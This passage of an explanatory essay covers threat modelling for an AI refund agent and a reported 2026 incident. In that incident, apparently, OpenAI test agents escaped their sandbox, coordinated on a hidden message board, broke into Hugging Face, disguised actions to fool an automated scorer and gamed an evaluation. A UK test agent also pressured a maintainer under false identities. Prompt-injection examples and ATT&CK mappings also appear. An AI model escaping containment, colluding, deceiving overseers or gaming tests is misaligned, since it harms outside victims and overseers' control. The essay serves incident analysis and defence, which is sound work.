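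Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as everyone else. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors, but they still did not correct fully for what was missing.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about threat modelling. The participants divided up failures on a diagram someone else had made, whereas the shop's engineers have to produce the list themselves. The participants were most like the manager who approves the release. She sees 40 ATLAS techniques, each with a control beside it, and has to judge how much risk remains. If she is like the participants, she will underestimate losses from anything not on the page, and a shorter list could make the agent look safer. A row for "other threats" may not help much, because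 the car diagram had a similar entry.

Slovic and colleagues also found that people overestimate dangers that are easy to remember. Participants judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, although strokes killed about 11 times as many people. A team could spend most of a meeting on a famous prompt injection and never mention customers who lie about broken pans. The same chapter cites research on flood plains, where people treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. A team that plans only from ATT&CK, which lists what attackers have already done, could make the same mistake.

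### An order of work for the shop

The evidence supports using both starting points, and it gives some reason to begin with the system:

1. Describe the agent, including its data flows, its permissions, what the shop could lose through it and what the engineers are assuming. Somebody who handles refunds today should check the description.
2. Ask each person to write down what could go wrong before anyone opens a catalogue. Include dishonest customers and failures that nobody intends.
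3. Pick the threats that could cost the most and work them out in detail.
4. Go through ATLAS and ATT&CK to find what the list has missed. Record a reason for each technique that does not apply.
5. Choose controls, test them on the agent, and return to the first step whenever the design changes.

Some senior air-traffic experts recommended this use of a catalogue when Labunets and colleagues interviewed them. One said to use it "after the brainstorming", to check that nothing was missing, and another agreed. Their advice fits the fault-tree experiments, since people who have already seen a list may find it harder to notice what it leaves out. But none of these studies compared teams that opened the catalogue early with teams that opened it late.

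The order also has a drawback for beginners, since engineers who have never heard of prompt injection may produce a very short list in step 2. Labunets and colleagues suggest that novices use catalogues mainly to find information, whereas experts use them to check their own ideas and to describe threats in consistent terms. A team with no security specialist could reasonably do step 4 earlier, as long as it has described its own system first. Otherwise, its engineers will have no good way to tell which entries apply.

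Step 3 comes early because of an industrial case study. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared threat analysis that considered risk at the start with analysis that left it until the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. Those who left risk until last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Overall productivity was about the same. One case study is limited evidence, but the shop cares more about losing thousands of dollars than about the length of its threat list, so it should start with the agent's power to pay out money.

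The engineers can shorten step 4 by using their diagram. Scandariato and colleagues describe an alternative to STRIDE by a practitioner named Dhillon, who adds facts to each part of the diagram, such as the programming language or the type of connection. He then compares the diagram with 35 patterns known to cause weaknesses. Dhillon reported that this took less time than STRIDE and found threats just as well, though his evidence was anecdotal. The shop could mark every place where the agent reads text that an outsider might have written, and check the prompt-injection entries against each one. This would cover emails and attachments, and would also lead the engineers to the tool descriptions they left out of their original diagram.

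In step 5, the system analysis may lead them to controls that work against threats from both lists. Suppose the payment service refuses to pay any customer more than $100 a month unless a staff member approves it. The customer with the ten broken pans now gets one automatic refund a month, or $120 over two months instead of $600. The same limit applies if hidden text in an email tells the agent to refund five orders, because the payment service enforces it regardless of what the agent has read. The limit would also catch some double refunds, including the one for $160. To catch the smaller ones, the shop needs to number each claim and have the payment service reject any claim it has already paid.

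An attacker with 200 customer accounts could still collect up to $20,000 a month despite the limit, so the shop would also want a limit on total refunds per day. Payment limits won't stop a poisoned tool from sending out order histories, so the engineers also have to read the tool descriptions before accepting an update from the supplier and restrict where the agent can send email.

### Signs that a team relied too much on the catalogue

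The easiest sign to check is a threat list in which every item has an ATLAS or ATT&CK identifier. This suggests that the team found no threats to its own system beyond those MITRE had already documented. But some teams add identifiers afterwards to make the list searchable, so a reviewer should ask which threats came up before anyone opened the catalogue. If nobody can name one, the team probably skipped step 2.

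The wording of a threat also shows whether it is specific to the product. "An attacker uses prompt injection to misuse the agent's tools" would fit thousands of products, whereas "An email tells the agent to refund the sender's last five orders" could only be about an agent that issues refunds, and an engineer can test it right away. The air-traffic assessors made the same distinction when they gave a 2 to threats that were not specific to the remote tower.

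A reviewer can then look for what the team missed. If every item involves an attacker, the team has probably not considered lost confirmations or out-of-date policies. It has probably also overlooked customers and employees who misuse their legitimate access if all the attackers are outsiders. Meeting attendance may explain these gaps, since a shop that invited only engineers and security staff left out the people who know how customers cheat.

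The reasons for rejecting techniques are also worth reviewing. "Not applicable because the agent cannot open links" is more useful than "not applicable" alone, because a reviewer can check the stated fact and see that it will no longer be true if the shop later lets the agent browse the web.

A threat model should also lead to changes in the system. IBM's *Using threat modeling manifesto to get going*, by one of the Manifesto's co-authors, accepts that a team may start threat modelling to satisfy its auditors. But the Manifesto values finding and fixing design problems above "checkbox compliance". If the shop's engineers matched 40 techniques to 40 existing controls and changed nothing in the agent, the design may already have been excellent, but it is more likely that they completed the checklist without looking for problems.

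Finally, a reviewer can compare when the threat list changed with when the agent changed. Suppose the engineers update the list every time MITRE releases a new version of ATLAS, but didn't review it when the shop raised the refund limit from $100 to $500. The ten-pan customer could now do the same thing with ten $400 mixers, for a loss of $4,000, while the list would still put the loss at $600, if it includes her case at all.

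## An attack by a developer's own agents: Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being told to. The incident is a hard test for a threat model built from ATT&CK or ATLAS, because both catalogues describe what an adversary does, and the only adversary here was OpenAI's own software.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's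 report.

### Two months of warnings

Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could fetch software packages from a service inside OpenAI. They also used that service to pass messages to each other and, eventually, to get out of the sandbox.

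| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin to leave each other notes on the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service. Staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
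| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brings the service down. OpenAI finds the break-in, blocks the routes it knows about and resumes its cyber tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It tells Hugging Face, then the public |

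METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They sent over 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test results but would give the others useful information. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

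OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, whereas METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the test's automated scorer. METR's explanation fits the evidence better. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and within hours of starting the board they had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers, and they hoped to learn how it did this from records on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

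### What the catalogues had already named

A fair comparison uses only what an engineer could have read before July, which includes ATT&CK v19, from April, and the February update of ATLAS. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes that update as adding more techniques about agents. The table matches the agents' actions to v19's tactics. The choice of tactics is an interpretation of the two August reports and does not come from MITRE.

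| What the agents did | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|
| Searched the internet for exposed Hugging Face logins | Reconnaissance |
| Stored tools and data in an outsider's online account | Resource Development |
| Ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Execution |
| Gained administrator rights there | Privilege Escalation |
| Collected more passwords and keys | Credential Access |
| Moved between groups of servers | Lateral Movement |
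| Sent the servers instructions and picked up the results | Command and Control |
| Copied out private code and data | Exfiltration |
| Disguised some actions in their own transcripts | Stealth |
| Shared discoveries and divided up the work | No obvious tactic |

METR found disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests, and the agents' stated reason was always to fool the automated scorer. An analyst who saw only the label Stealth would wrongly assume that the agents were hiding from security staff. The gap in the last row is the same one Anthropic found when it labelled attacks in which people used Claude.

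Several security companies published their own mappings. Deepwatch used both ATT&CK and ATLAS and listed "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as the intrusion set, a field that normally holds the name of a hacking group. Rescana mapped the attack to several ATT&CK techniques, including Exploit Public-Facing Application. Elastic matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers could already enable.

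These mappings suggest that ATT&CK suited Hugging Face's side of the incident well. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's account as the victim's view. An intruder exploited flaws in the company's dataset processing, stole credentials and moved through its network over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an autonomous agent system, but its defenders had to do much the same work as against a person.

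Secure Blink, working only from OpenAI's first disclosure, argued that the incident did not fit ATT&CK's way of describing campaigns because it had no human operator, no command channel and no lasting attacker infrastructure. OpenAI's later report contradicts the second point, since the agents set up a command channel, and weakens the third, since they used an outside account as a store for five days. Secure Blink also thought ATLAS was arguably a better fit for the model's behaviour. But ATLAS also assumes an adversary, so using it instead would not resolve the lack of one.

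ATLAS did have a relevant case, one of its entries on the open-source agent OpenClaw. A vendor's press release in the Chinook Observer calls it a near-identical precedent for the attack on Hugging Face. Attackers took credentials from configuration files and used an agent's add-on skills to get full control of a container, a sealed-off space for running software. ATT&CK also had a technique called Escape to Host, for breaking out of a container to the computer running it. So an engineer could have learned before July that an agent might do these things. But attackers were directing the agent in the OpenClaw case, so its obvious lesson was to keep outsiders away from one's agents.

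### Facts about OpenAI's own tests

The rest of what a threat model needed was particular to OpenAI. Four assumptions behind the tests turned out to be wrong:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet | Some did in May, and others did in July |
| Agents on separate tasks work alone | About 1,200 shared a message board |
| Every task has a solution | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
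| An agent's work ends when its run ends | Later agents found and used keys that earlier ones had left behind |

The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board. Its engineers could not have learned from any catalogue that some of their test questions were impossible. They could have found out by asking what a very persistent agent would do with a task it could not solve, the kind of question the kitchenware shop's engineers asked about their refund agent.

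The motive also mattered for Hugging Face, because companies considering who might attack them usually think of criminals after money or spies after secrets. According to Elastic, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the intruders accessed was solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, in five datasets. Few criminals would want those solutions, but they were very useful to an agent trying to pass the test.

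### Ignored alarms or the wrong attacker?

One reading is that the existing checklists were good enough but OpenAI did not act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a similar view. The timeline supports this reading. In June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, a standard ATT&CK technique. Staff correctly traced the scan to its source but let the run continue. OpenAI itself writes that least privilege, separation of systems and strong authentication remain as vital as ever, all of which were in NIST's catalogue long before the incident.

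OpenAI also had safeguards that it wasn't using in these tests. In preliminary experiments after the attack, it gave models the instructions and software that its customers' coding agents normally run with, and the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI ran these experiments on its own models and knew by then what to look for, so the safeguards might have helped less in July than these results suggest.

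The other reading is that a catalogue built around outside adversaries draws attention away from an organisation's own systems. If an engineer at OpenAI had gone through ATLAS in April, she would have found entries on planting text in an agent's memory and on misusing its tools, and might have marked them "not applicable, because no outsider can reach the sandbox". She would have been right about outsiders, but ATT&CK would have helped her more if she had put the company's own agent in the attacker's place. The agent already had a valid login to the package service, so Valid Accounts, Exploitation for Privilege Escalation and Escape to Host would have been worth testing.

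People had made this criticism before July. In March, RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) criticized response plans for assuming a human adversary. At a NIST workshop in May, Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) presented an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. Her examples of unintentional failures, such as discrimination and user error, are very different from hacking another company, but the figure suggests that a list of adversaries' techniques leaves out a lot.

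The evidence from this incident favours the first reading. OpenAI had already treated its own models as a possible source of trouble, since its controls were meant to stop its agents from making unauthorised connections. Its description of the test environment mentions neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS, so there is no sign that either catalogue misled anyone. From late May, its staff also had direct evidence of agents getting out, which was a better warning than any list could provide.

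The second reading may help explain the decision in June, though. Staff would probably not have left a stranger's malware running if it had been scanning the network. But ExploitGym agents were supposed to be hacking something, so staff may have taken hostile activity from them as a sign that the test was working. This is a guess, since OpenAI does not explain the decision. If it is right, staff recognized the technique but misjudged what it meant when their own agent used it.

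A catalogue of attacks also does little to explain why the agents behaved this way. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) as of security. During training, agents sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their tasks, and this behaviour became more common. Engineers would have had to look for this pattern in the training records.

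### How NIST and MITRE now classify such incidents

Before the attack, NIST had mostly thought of AI systems as victims. In slides from the May workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) gave a working definition under which the AI system is the victim or target of an incident.

On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the agencies' new category, the "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI). In these incidents, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. The AI system causes the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity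 incident a system or its data is the target, though one event can be both.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If hidden instructions on a web page had led the agents to attack Hugging Face, the damage could have been the same, but the agencies would not have treated the agents' actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The real attack fits the new category even though many agents were following assignments from other agents, because the agents giving the assignments were neither the operator nor an outside adversary, and the definition allows for several agents acting together.

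The events of 26 May would probably have qualified too, since agents had already got past controls on internet access. Senior staff might have heard about the events sooner if there had been a name for them. Other parts of the document are more relevant to what went wrong. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should have policies for shutting agents down after unintended activity, and should resume tests only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the package service.

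The new category is less useful to the organisation under attack. In a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it had no way to know whether a person was directing the agents, so it could not have told a control incident from an ordinary attack. It needed the operator to come forward, which happened four days later. The practices ask operators to share details with the public as early as feasible, but compliance is voluntary.

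NIST is also revising SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. If the second part is added, the revision would cover accidents as well as attacks, unlike ATLAS.

MITRE released ATT&CK v20 three days before the NIST practices came out. Its summary of the release mentions neither the Hugging Face incident nor a category for attacks without an adversary. MITRE excludes behaviour seen only in red-team exercises, a rule that is hard to apply here because the agents were taking part in a test that Hugging Face had not agreed to join.

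Another incident like OpenAI's occurred that month. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. He refused, and investigators found no harm. The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not have to escape to get it.

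The article proposes a standard report for such cases that covers the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. An ATT&CK label could record that the agent tried to tamper with a software project, but only the operator can say what the agent was assigned to do and what boundary it crossed. Without that information, a reader could not tell whether the attacker was this agent or a criminal.
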